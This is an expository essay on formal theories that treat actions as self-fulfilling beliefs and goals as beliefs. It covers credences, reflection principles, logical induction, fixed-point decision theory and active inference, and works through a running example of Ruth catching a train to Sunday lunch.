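# Goals as beliefs and values as persistent goals: formal definitions and what they say about value stability

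## Beliefs, goals, preferences, intentions and values

Theories of rational action usually separate an agent's beliefs, which describe how the world is or probably is, from its desires, which describe what it wants and which mathematical versions represent as a utility function. Decision theory, economics and much of artificial intelligence rely on this separation, as do people when they explain someone's actions by what she believed and wanted. A few philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers have tried to do without it, wholly or in part. In the boldest version, an action is a belief that makes itself true, a goal is a belief about the future that depends on what the agent expects itself to do, and a value is a goal that lasts. An agent modeled this way, with no utility function separate from its beliefs, is a belief-based agent.

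### Credences and possible worlds

A credence is the probability that an agent assigns to a statement, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Suppose Ruth plans to take the 9:10 train to Sunday lunch with her mother. She might give credence 0.9 to the statement that the train will arrive on time. Her credences must be consistent, so she must then give 0.1 to its negation. On the usual rule for updating on evidence, when Ruth learns E, her new credence in a statement H becomes her old credence in H given E, which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). If her credence that the train would arrive on time given a strike was 0.5, then learning only that there is a strike lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.5.

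Logicians more often treat belief as a yes-or-no matter, and since Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) they have usually analysed it using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be. An agent believes a statement when it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Ruth considers some worlds in which the train is late and some in which it is on time, so she believes neither. The train leaves from platform 2 in all of them, so she believes that it does. If there are finitely many worlds and each has nonzero probability, believing a statement in this sense means having a credence of 1 in it, which is much stronger than the everyday word suggests.

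Under this definition, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, including theorems that nobody has yet proved. If p is true in all of Ruth's worlds and q follows logically from p, then q is true in all of them too. This well-known problem is called logical omniscience, and logicians mostly tolerate it as an idealisation.

Ruth's own actions also vary from world to world. In some worlds she catches the 9:10, and in others she stays in bed. Neither definition distinguishes statements about what she will do from statements about what the railway will do.

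### The standard model

The standard model of choice adds a utility function U, which attaches a number to each outcome, higher for better. The expected utility of an act a is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each outcome given the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

The agent picks the act with the highest total. (Causal decision theorists replace P(o | a) with a probability that the act would bring the outcome about. For Ruth the two come to the same thing.)

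Suppose Ruth gives utility 10 to arriving in time for lunch, 4 to arriving late and 5 to staying at home. Her credence in arriving on time is 0.9 by train and 0.7 by car. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 for the train, 8.2 for the car and 5 for staying at home, so she takes the train. News of the strike changes her credences but not her utilities. The train's expected utility falls to 7, and she drives. If she were instead tired enough to give staying at home a utility of 9.5, she would stay at home even with her original credences. Her utilities and credences can therefore change independently, which a belief-based model does not allow.

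Ruth's utilities may be a way of describing her preferences rather than quantities in her head. Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that an agent whose preferences among acts obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Those preferences determine a single probability function, and they determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit. Many economists take this to mean that preferences are fundamental and utility is a convenient summary of them.

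### Five notions in one example

Ordinary speech runs "want", "goal" and "value" together, and so do some technical papers. Ruth's Sunday separates them well enough.

Ruth has a desire to see her mother and a desire to sleep late. Desires can conflict, and a person can have one for years without acting on it. A preference compares two options. Ruth ranks visiting her mother above sleeping late, and taking the train above driving. A person can prefer one option to another even if she dislikes both.

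A goal, in the everyday sense, is an outcome someone is working towards. Ruth's goal is to be at her mother's table by noon. Her desire for a lie-in never became a goal, because she chose the visit instead.

An intention is a commitment to a future action that guides further planning. If Ruth intends to take the 9:10 train, she turns down an invitation to breakfast, buys a ticket, sets an alarm, and stops considering whether to drive instead unless something new comes up. Michael Bratman made this role in planning central to his account of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). This role also distinguishes intention from preference, since Ruth might have no preference between the 9:10 and the 9:25 and still have to intend to take one of them.

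A value lasts across times and situations. Ruth, for example, values closeness to her family, so her goal this week is to have lunch with them on Sunday. That goal ends once lunch is over, but the value remains and will lead to other goals, such as finding a good doctor if her mother falls ill.

Preference and intention can also diverge over time. On Saturday night Ruth prefers the early train, but at six on Sunday morning she may prefer her bed. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a person sets an alarm because tomorrow's self will want to sleep in. The same post describes Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working and would do better to go to bed early. He stays up because he doesn't believe that his future selves will work hard even if he rests for their sake. Dean doesn't lack desire, and he knows what he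 would like his life to look like. The belief-based picture is attractive partly because it fits cases like his, where a missing belief causes a failure usually blamed on weak desire.

### Direction of fit

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if butter is on both lists and the man has put margarine in his basket, the detective has made a mistake in writing and should correct his list. It would be absurd for the shopper to correct his own list, because his mistake was in what he did, and the remedy is to go back for butter.

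Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's list, which is wrong if it doesn't match the world. A desire is like the shopper's list, because a person whose desire doesn't match the world tries to change the world. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), Michael Smith described the difference in terms of dispositions. A belief that p tends to go away when the person perceives that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to persist and disposes the person to make p true.

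Against this background, "a goal is a belief" sounds like a category mistake. Suppose the railway cancels the 9:10. Ruth's credence that she will be at the table by noon should fall, but she still has the goal of being there, so she looks up buses. If she kept her credence high because she wanted the lunch, that would be wishful thinking, and she might miss the bus. People also pursue things they think they will probably not get. Vazquez Nuñez (2026) concedes in *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* that the definition of a goal proposed there does not yet cover someone who sets out to win an Olympic medal but at first thinks it unlikely.

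The objection has less force against self-fulfilling beliefs. Suppose that on Saturday evening Ruth thinks, "I will take the 9:10". The timetable doesn't settle whether this is true, and her past behaviour may not either. If she comes to believe it, she packs a bag and goes, but if she comes to believe that she will stay in bed, she leaves the alarm off and stays. Either belief would match the world once she held it, and so pass the test for a good belief, but it would match because she had acted on it and changed the world to fit. The attempt to merge beliefs with goals starts from beliefs of this kind. On this account, the lunch counts as a goal because Ruth expects it and her expectation depends on what she believes she will do.

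A defender of the two-part picture can reasonably reply that Ruth's decision gets her onto the train and her belief only records it. The merger works only if there is no decision separate from the belief and the bodily machinery that responds to it. Introspection seems unlikely to settle whether there is one, so the case for the merger has to rest on what the merger explains.

### Why merge them anyway

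One complaint about the standard model is that it takes actions and utilities as given. In the calculation above, whoever wrote the example chose Ruth's three possible acts and the utilities of their outcomes. In game theory, the modeller likewise lists each player's possible moves and payoffs before the analysis begins. This does no harm when advising Ruth or predicting a market, but it leaves open why some events count as her actions and what about her makes 10 the right utility for lunch. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* offers notions of action and goal that are well defined without a reward or utility function, and presents this as a benefit.

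The other complaint is that most formal theories treat the agent as separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, can hold the whole game in his mind, and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, and her choice of action is itself a fact about it. The paper's example of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

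Emmy's position can leave the expected-utility formula undefined. If Ruth knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the train, her credence that she drives is 0. Her credence in arriving late given that she drives is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so she has no score for the car to compare with the train's.

An agent that reasons by proof instead can do worse than get stuck, because its proofs can lead it to choose the smaller of two rewards. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that must take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and whose only goal is money. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose there were a proof of "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". The program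 would find it and take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" with a false condition counts as true whatever follows it. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement's provability implies its truth can also prove the statement. A proof therefore exists, and a program that searches long enough finds it and takes the five, so more thinking does not help.

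Treating actions as beliefs removes the need for an external score for acts the agent already knows it won't perform, but it doesn't obviously produce better choices. Ruth's belief "I will stay in bed" is as self-fulfilling as "I will take the 9:10", so a belief-based model still has to explain why she would end up with one and not the other.

### Where the proposal comes from

Parts of the idea are decades old. Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, and she borrowed Aquinas's phrase to describe such knowledge as "the cause of what it understands". The mainstream instead followed Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which explained an action by a desire (or some similar attitude) paired with a belief. Bratman then argued that intentions are a third kind of state that does not reduce to desires and beliefs. David Velleman,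 in *Practical Reflection* (1989), came closest to the present proposal by treating intentions as self-fulfilling expectations, though he still relied on a desire to motivate them. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized much of Bratman's account in a modal logic and defined a persistent goal as one that the agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible.

Two other lines of work came from outside philosophy. Active inference, which treats preferred outcomes as things an organism predicts, began in neuroscience with Karl Friston and others. In the AXRP interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit called the field very ambitious and said its proponents claim to have a highly general theory of agency in living systems. Logical induction, from 2016, is a mathematical theory of reasoners that hold credences about logical statements, including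 statements about their own credences.

The proposals that join these strands are recent and informal. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index dates Richard Ngo's post *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* to 27 June 2026. Ngo is an independent researcher who, according to MATS's *Richard Ngo*, formerly worked on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI. Vazquez Nuñez, whom he mentored at MATS, a programme for research on AI alignment, governance and security, followed with *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* on 5 July and *Two Paths from Logical Induction: Part 0* on 2 September. These forum posts set out definitions and hopes for a theory, and the July post lists a full mathematical model among the things still missing. The theorems come from the older work and concern its formalisms.

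The lack of theorems matters for value stability, the property that an agent's values stay the same through a stated class of changes, such as new evidence or self-modification. Under the standard model, evidence changes an agent's credences but not its utilities. Evidence can affect every part of a belief-based agent, so learning might change what it values. Emmy can also rewrite herself, so she has to consider whether her original goals would survive.

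## Actions as beliefs that make themselves true

If catching the 9:10 train is to be one of Ruth's beliefs, and not something she does after forming her beliefs, she needs beliefs about her own beliefs. She has to know something like "if I believe I will catch the train, I will catch it". Otherwise she can only forecast whether she will catch it, as she would forecast the weather. But an agent that can form statements about its own credences can also form statements for which no credence seems right, and a theory of self-fulfilling beliefs has to deal with those first.

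### A sentence that no credence fits

Let L be the sentence "my credence in L is below one half", and suppose the agent always knows its own credences exactly. If its credence in L is 0.3, it knows that L is true, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is 0.8, it knows that L is false, so its credence should be 0. The same is true if its credence is exactly one half, since one half is not below one half. So whatever credence the agent has in L, knowing that credence gives it a reason to change it.

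Banning such sentences would not help much, because an agent that can do arithmetic and refer to its own credences can construct L by the method Kurt Gödel used to construct sentences about their own provability. An ordinary statement such as "The lamp will be lit at noon" can cause the same problem as L. An engineer could wire the lamp to a device that reads the agent's credence in that statement and lights the lamp only if the credence is below one half.

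### Being almost certain of oneself

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out by giving up the assumption that the agent knows its credences exactly. They worked on it at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Readers of *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* discuss the central condition, the reflection principle. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b,

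if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The P outside the quotation marks is the agent's actual credence, and the P inside them is the agent's own name for that credence. An agent with credence 0.3 in rain is therefore certain that this credence lies between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and between any other two fractions on either side of 0.3. It need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.3.

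If the agent's credence in L were below one half, the principle would make it certain of that. Since that is what L states, its credence in L would then have to be 1. If its credence were above one half, it would be certain that L is false, so its credence would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so its credence must be one half. The agent is then certain that its credence in L lies within any positive distance of one half, however small, but it cannot conclude from the principle whether it is below one half. It gives equal credence to "just below" and "not below", so it gives L one half, as required. The agent is uncertain about its credence only by an infinitesimal amount, meaning one smaller than any positive fraction, and that is enough to block the paradox.

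Christiano and his colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some assignment of credences obeys the principle for every sentence at once. The proof doesn't show how to compute that assignment, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that an agent can obey the principle and be certain that its credences are coherent, but must give credence 0 to the statement that its credences are coherent and also satisfy a version of the principle stated in its own language. This limit is awkward for a theory in which agents act through what they believe about themselves.

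Catrin Campbell-Moore proposes another repair in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015). She builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which a paradoxical sentence can lack a truth value. She states the rule of introspection using a truth predicate, so that if it is true that the credence in φ is at least α, the agent is certain that this is true. The rule therefore does not apply to statements about credence that lack a truth value.

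### Logical induction

None of this specifies how an agent should arrive at its credences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for doing so, meant for uncertainty about mathematics, such as whether a distant digit of π is a 7.

The algorithm runs in steps called days. A deductive process, such as a program that searches for proofs in arithmetic, keeps adding to a list of sentences it has established. Each day the reasoner assigns every sentence a credence, which Garrabrant and colleagues treat as a market price. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.5 in φ means the reasoner will buy or sell shares in φ at 50 cents. The traders are programs that place orders based on the prices so far.

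Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing at 60 cents sentences that the process will prove a week later. A trader that has found the pattern buys one share a day. It never has more than seven unsettled shares, so it never risks more than $4.20. It makes 40 cents on each share, so its profit grows without limit. To value unsettled shares, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of true and false that agrees with the sentences proved so far and respects words like "and" and "not". A trader exploits the prices if its worth, over all days and all these assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time (in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the day number) exploits its prices.

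An old argument for obeying the laws of probability is that violating them exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee that she loses. Someone who knows a theorem can make a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't, so avoiding every Dutch book requires logical omniscience. The criterion is more reasonable because it requires avoiding only the Dutch books that an efficient program can keep finding.

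Most of the theorems are proved by showing that a simple trader could exploit the prices if they lacked some desirable property. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. Each price must therefore converge to a limit. Similar arguments show that the limits obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

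The self-knowledge theorem resembles the reflection principle. Let φₙ be a sentence that an efficient program picks out on day n, and let pₙ be the inductor's credence in φₙ on that day. If pₙ lies between a and b by at least a small margin, the inductor's credence that pₙ is between a and b approaches 1 as n grows. If pₙ lies outside that range by at least the same margin, this credence approaches 0. The margin can shrink toward zero over time, so the inductor's doubt about its own credences is small and diminishing, whereas the 2013 agent's doubt was infinitesimal.

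To express the paradox, let Lₙ be the sentence "the price of Lₙ on day n is below one half". If the price is clearly below one half, the sentence is true and a buyer makes more than 50 cents a share. If the price is clearly above one half, the sentence is false and a seller makes more than 50 cents a share. Traders can't keep making these profits against an inductor, so the price approaches one half. If the sentence uses another fraction p strictly between 0 and 1 instead of one half, the price approaches p.

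Inductors also come to trust their later credences. Roughly, an inductor's current credence in φ, given that its credence in φ on some later day will be above p, is about p or more.

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen features people have wanted in a reasoner of this sort. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, that a computer can run it and that traders cannot exploit it, and proved that ten of the others follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures part of what reasoning well involves. The features the algorithm lacks include efficiency and the ability to decide which questions are worth thinking about.

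### Why nobody can run the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues construct an inductor by listing all the efficient traders and combining more of them each day into a single trading firm, with smaller budgets for later traders. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. Such prices exist because traders must respond continuously to prices. The permitted gains shrink so fast that their total stays finite, so the firm cannot exploit the prices. No single trader can exploit them either, because the firm gives each trader a fixed share of its budget and could then exploit them too.

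Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It finds the prices by brute force, trying different combinations of fractions, and over time it has to simulate every efficient trader. It can't drop the ones with tiny budgets, because an unlimited profit multiplied by a tiny number is still unlimited. The criterion is also demanding. A program can compute the nth digit of π in polynomial time, so for large enough n, an inductor must give the correct nth digit a probability near 1 by about day n. A sensible person who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit gives each possibility one in ten, but an inductor does this for digits so distant that no efficient method predicts them.

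The guarantees also concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. A logical inductor can have any credences on any finite number of days and still qualify as one. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain what Ruth believes on the one Sunday morning when she catches or misses her train, and it can at most support claims about her habits.

### What makes a belief an action

Logical induction shows that an agent can hold beliefs of the form "if I believe X, then X will come true" without paradox. Ngo draws on this result when he defines actions as the beliefs that an agent expects to come true because it holds them and an external actuator responds. An actuator is whatever turns the belief into an event. In Ngo's example, his nervous system detects the belief "I will move my arm" and then moves the arm. He contrasts this self-predictive model with the standard model of choice.

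*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* defines actions more loosely, as some of the beliefs that become more likely to be true when the agent believes them. Vazquez Nuñez says such beliefs have the "hyperstition property" and gives the example "I grab that glass of water." In the September post, Vazquez Nuñez adds that an agent able to learn should discover which of its beliefs the actuator responds to, as it discovers any other regularity. If so, nobody has to give the agent a list of its possible actions, a requirement that was one of the complaints about the standard model.

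Let f(c) be the chance that a statement φ comes true if the agent's credence in φ is c. For "it will rain tomorrow", f is flat, because the rain doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The looser definition requires only that f rise as c rises. Ngo's requires f(1) to be close to 1 and f(0) to be well below it. The condition on f(0) rules out statements like "the sun will rise tomorrow", which will come true whether or not Ruth believes it, so her belief isn't what brings the event about.

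### FixDT

Abram Demski had already worked out how an agent might choose among such beliefs. His post *FixDT* (2023), short for fixed-point decision theory, draws on ideas from Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and others. Instead of starting with credences, the agent starts with a view of how the world responds to its credences, which for a single statement is the function f. It then settles on a credence c under two constraints. The epistemic constraint is that c = f(c), so that the credence equals the actual chance of the event, given that the agent holds that credence. A credence with this property is a fixed point. Where there are several, the instrumental constraint tells the agent to take the one with the highest expected utility. (In the full version f takes a whole probability distribution to another, but one statement is enough to see how it works.)

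Suppose Ruth's body gets her onto the 9:10 if her credence that she will catch it is above one half, and otherwise leaves her in bed:

f(c) = 1 if c > ½, and f(c) = 0 if c ≤ ½.

The only fixed points, where c = f(c), are 0 and 1, and each is perfectly accurate if Ruth adopts it. A credence of 0.7 is not a fixed point, because f(0.7) = 1. If she were 70 percent sure every Sunday, she would catch the train every Sunday and should have been surer. With the utilities used earlier, catching the train has an expected utility of 9.4 and staying at home has 5, so she settles on 1. She then needs no further decision, because her body responds to the belief.

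Demski prefers a curve without jumps. With f(c) = 3c² − 2c³, for example, 0 and 1 are still fixed points, and so is 1/2. At 1/2, the agent leaves it to chance whether she goes, and her expected utility is 7.2, halfway between 9.4 and 5. She still settles on 1.

In the lamp example, f(c) = 1 if c is below one half and f(c) = 0 otherwise, so no credence c equals f(c) and the agent can't satisfy the epistemic constraint. Demski avoids this by requiring f to be continuous. A continuous curve that starts at or above 0 when c = 0 and ends at or below 1 when c = 1 must meet the line f(c) = c somewhere. If the agent thinks that the lamp's chance falls steeply but smoothly from 1 to 0 as its credence goes from 0.49 to 0.51, it settles on one half, the same answer as before. Demski defends the requirement as a limit on the agent's knowledge of itself, not a fact about lamps. If the real device has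 a sharp threshold, the agent is wrong about it.

The epistemic constraint is a substantial addition, because rewarding a predictor for accuracy does not by itself lead it to a fixed point. Suppose an event has probability f(c) = 0.05 + 0.9c when the predictor reports c, and the predictor is penalised by the square of its error. The only fixed point is one half, where the expected penalty is 0.25. If the predictor reports 0, the event has a 5 percent chance and the expected penalty falls to 0.05, because the slightly false report makes the event more predictable. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a 2022 LessWrong post, makes the general point.

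FixDT is also only partly belief-based, because it turns actions into beliefs but keeps a separate utility function to choose among the fixed points. Ngo objects that this brings back the search for the best option, which the self-predictive model was meant to remove, and the problems that come with that search, such as the five-and-ten problem. Choosing this way also requires the agent to find every fixed point before it can act.

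### Learning what one controls

Demski's own doubts are about how a robot would learn which motors respond to its credences. If someone has to tell it, that person is still giving it a list of actions. The robot could find out for itself if it could try each credence and measure the resulting chance that the motor turns on, but it observes only whether the motor turned on, given the credence it happened to settle on.

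He argues that a good fixed point can therefore remain undiscovered forever. Suppose a motor follows the smooth curve f(c) = 3c² − 2c³ and the robot would do better with the motor on. The robot divides its trust between this correct hypothesis and a rival on which every credence c leads to a chance of c/2, and its overall view is the weighted average of the two. Both hypotheses map 0 to 0, so 0 is a fixed point of the average, and it is the only one once the rival has more than a fifth of the weight. The robot then settles on 0 and the motor stays off, as both hypotheses predicted. This gives the robot no evidence against the rival, which is wrong about what would have happened at 1, so the robot never discovers that it could have turned the motor on.

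A reviewer of the post sketched a more hopeful case. An agent watches two switches, each of which is up or down at every step. One responds to the agent's credence and the other behaves like a fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose the responsive switch amplifies the agent's credence, so that a credence of 0.68 that it will be up makes it come up about 85 percent of the time. If the agent gives the two possibilities equal weight, it can consistently hold a credence of about 0.68 that each switch will be up. The responsive switch then comes up more often than the other, so the agent soon has evidence about which one it controls. As the evidence builds, its consistent credence climbs towards 1 for the responsive switch and drops to one half for the other.

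The example works only because the switch exaggerates the agent's credences. If it damped them instead, one half would be the only fixed point and the agent would have nothing to choose between. Demski similarly expects an agent to be able to learn only the fixed points that nearby credences move towards, and he points out that these may be the bad ones. Neither he nor the reviewer offers a theorem.

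Mathematical work on self-prediction has gone further for agents that keep a reward. Recent extensions of AIXI describe Bayesian agents that predict both their own actions and their observations, and that treat uncertainty about themselves as part of their uncertainty about the world. Such agents can reason about others that run similar algorithms, and can cooperate in ways that an agent like Alexei, who is outside his environment, cannot. Demski mentions a simpler version, in which an agent that believes another's probability of cooperating is tied to its own can settle on a fixed point where both probably cooperate, though he knows of no proof that agents would learn to do this. This work suggests that self-prediction can be treated rigorously, but it doesn't show that an action is only a prediction.

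### Placebos, elections and a hostile predictor

Placebos are a good test of these definitions because the patient's belief affects her recovery, but recovering isn't something she does. Suppose her chance of recovery is 30 percent if she is sure she won't recover and 50 percent if she is sure she will, so that f(c) = 0.3 + 0.2c, where c is her credence that she will recover and f(c) is her actual chance. Believing in recovery makes it more likely, so "I will recover" is a candidate for an action under the looser definition, which is based on raising the probability. But c = f(c) has only one solution, 0.375, so if she is accurate, she has no choice about what to believe. Her belief influences her recovery without giving her an option to recover. Ngo's stricter wording correctly excludes this case, since even certainty gives her only a 50 percent chance of recovery.

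Confidence is a harder case because the belief "I'm confident", an example from the LessWrong topic page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, can make itself true, and so can its opposite. In *On decision-prediction fixed points*, someone who thinks she is competent works at improving and becomes competent, while someone who thinks she is not gives up trying. Either belief turns out to be true, so she could not have used evidence beforehand to decide which to adopt. Ngo concludes that Bayesian updating cannot describe how people form an identity, because they often have to choose between several self-fulfilling beliefs.

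Ngo also considers a candidate whose supporters can tell that she sincerely expects to win and help her for that reason. If her chance of winning is 80 percent when her credence is above 0.6 and 20 percent otherwise, then credences of 0.2 and 0.8 are both fixed points, and moving from the lower to the higher greatly improves her chance. Ngo calls holding such a belief action-like, and he sees no sharp line between it and moving an arm. But other people do the canvassing and voting. Her belief is partly self-fulfilling, but it isn't about her own behaviour, and most people would call winning the result of what she and her supporters did.

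Demski uses the example of a news network to show what choosing a belief may and may not involve. The network forecasts bank runs, and its forecasts help to cause them. If either of two forecasts would prove accurate once published, the network can honestly publish the one with fewer runs. But if its executives, alarmed by a rising number of runs, tell reporters to cut every honest forecast by 10 percent, the published figures are no longer the network's credences. Viewers who notice can reverse the cut.

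With a hostile predictor, f decreases as the agent's credence rises. For example, a practical joker might read Ruth's credence that she will catch the 9:10, block her street if it is one half or more, and otherwise drive her to the station. This has the same structure as the lamp example. If Ruth doesn't know about the joker, she can catch the train by expecting to miss it, but once she understands the arrangement, no confident expectation is stable. Catching the train then no longer seems to be something she can simply do. Ngo notes that an uncooperative actuator makes self-fulfilling beliefs unstable, and suggests that a decision problem might count as fair when the outside world is cooperative in the right way. The standard model has no easy way around this problem either, because if an agent knows what it has decided, a predictor can read the decision from its credences.

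### Drawing a boundary around the agent

The election example reflects a broader difficulty: the definition doesn't separate actions from their consequences. In the July post, "I will be hydrated" comes true whenever the agent believes it, but the action is drinking the water. Demski accepts this blurring and sees no difference in kind between fingers that type what he expects them to type and troops that go where a general expects them to go.

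Vazquez Nuñez does want to distinguish actions from the agent's other beliefs, and an appendix to *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* does so with an idea from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of such a network. Once you know the variables in the blanket, learning about one part gives you no further information about the other. The appendix distinguishes statements about the agent's beliefs, its actuator, and the rest of the world. Influence, which the post calls "flow", runs from the beliefs to the actuator and from the actuator to the world, and can mean either logical implication or statistical dependence. The appendix defines the agent's actions as a smallest set of its beliefs such that each is self-fulfilling and together they form a Markov blanket between its remaining beliefs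 and the actuator.

If you know whether Ruth believes she will lift the glass, also knowing whether she believes she will be hydrated doesn't help you predict what her arm will do. The blanket therefore includes the belief about lifting but doesn't need the belief about hydration.

How well this works depends on what counts as the actuator, which the post doesn't specify. A candidate's face may show her confidence without her expecting it to. If her face is part of the actuator, her belief that she will win affects the actuator directly, so the blanket has to include that belief. The same applies to a placebo that works through nerves or hormones, if those count as part of the actuator. Statistical dependence also can't separate beliefs that always occur together. If Ruth always holds the beliefs "I will press the switch" and "the light will come on" together or not at all, either one predicts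 her arm's movement equally well, and the smallest set could contain either. Interpreting flow as causation would favour the belief about pressing the switch, but then the agent would need a causal model of itself before it could have any actions.

*An informal definition of goals for embedded agents*, a short earlier post from the same mentorship programme, is more explicit about needing a boundary first. It starts by dividing the world into the agent, the external world and the dynamics between them, which include observations and actions, and refers to work by Demski and Andrew Critch for the mathematics. That order seems more honest. The blanket may sort an agent's beliefs well once the agent's boundary is specified, but the definition of action can't also supply that boundary.

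### Certainty and choice

Vazquez Nuñez raises an objection that applies to logical inductors in particular. If actions are beliefs, then deciding is just the process by which beliefs settle, and perhaps it feels like choosing because the agent can't tell in advance how they will settle. But an inductor's credences converge, so it has less and less of this uncertainty and would lose its agency as it approached ideal rationality.

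The convergence theorem doesn't support quite so strong a conclusion, because it is about the price of a single sentence over time, and the inductor's action each day is described by a new sentence. The inductor could be uncertain about each of these sentences in advance, as it is about the sentences Lₙ, which it never learns to predict. But if its behaviour follows a pattern that an efficient program can compute, and the deductive process eventually confirms what it did, it will learn the pattern and become nearly certain of each action beforehand. The objection therefore applies to agents whose behaviour is regular in this way, and we would expect a sensible agent to be fairly regular.

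One can also deny that certainty rules out choice. On Sunday morning Ruth may be sure that she will catch the train because she has decided to catch it, as philosophers who identify intention with belief would expect. Her certainty then results from her choice, so it would be strange to treat it as evidence that she didn't choose.

That reply still doesn't explain why she settled on the train rather than staying in bed. *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that an agent whose credences have not yet converged may choose its beliefs, but then objects that beliefs shouldn't be arbitrary. FixDT avoids the arbitrariness with a utility function. Ngo has suggested returning to the 2013 probabilistic logic, in which the agent always keeps an infinitesimal doubt about its own credences and more than one assignment of credences can satisfy the reflection principle. Vazquez Nuñez hopes that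 a theory of choice could start from these permitted assignments. But the principle permits an assignment on which Ruth stays in bed as readily as one on which she goes to lunch, so something besides accuracy has to favour the lunch.

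## Goals as beliefs about future actions

In active inference, a bias in Ruth's expectations favours the lunch. An organism expects what is good for it more confidently than the evidence warrants, and then acts to make that expectation come true. On this view, a goal is a belief held with artificially high credence.

Two informal proposals from 2026 try to avoid the inflated credence. Vazquez Nuñez defines a goal as a statement that is likely and depends on the agent's action beliefs. Ngo defines it as a statement whose credence responds to drives, which are forces that pull credences upwards. Sunday lunch is a goal of Ruth's under all three definitions, so telling them apart requires harder examples.

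### Expecting to be well

*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, a short post written at MATS, uses thirst as an example. A person has a strong prior expectation of being hydrated. When her mouth goes dry, that sensation is improbable under the expectation. She can remove the mismatch by revising the expectation or by drinking, and because the expectation is too strong to change, she drinks.

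Neuroscientists who work on active inference describe movement in the same way. The brain predicts the sensations the arm would produce if it had already moved, and reflexes in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the sensations match. The prediction takes the place of a motor command. This works only if the brain briefly gives little weight to the evidence that the arm has not moved.

The quantity that perception and action both reduce is called variational free energy. Write o for what the person observes, s for the hidden state of the world that causes it (here, how much water her body holds), P for her model of how the two are related, and Q(s) for her current beliefs about s. Then

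F = D(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)) − ln P(o).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. D(q ‖ p) is the sum of q · ln(q/p) over all possibilities, which is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. The first term therefore measures how far her beliefs are from the ones Bayes' rule would give her, and she lowers it by perceiving better. The second term, −ln P(o), is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the observation was improbable. Changing her beliefs about s doesn't affect this term, but she can lower it by drinking, because that changes what she observes.

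Critics objected that a creature built to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston and his allies answered that a person's model gives a very low probability to sitting hungry in the dark, so the room would soon become surprising. This answer works only because the model's prior expectations include food, warmth and company, and those expectations therefore play the role that desires play in the standard model.

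### Planning as inference

Free energy in this form concerns the present observation. To plan, an agent can pretend that it has already reached its goal and infer what it must have done to get there. Researchers call this planning as inference, and its simplest form is Bayes' rule applied to one's own actions:

P(action | goal) = P(goal | action) · P(action) / P(goal).

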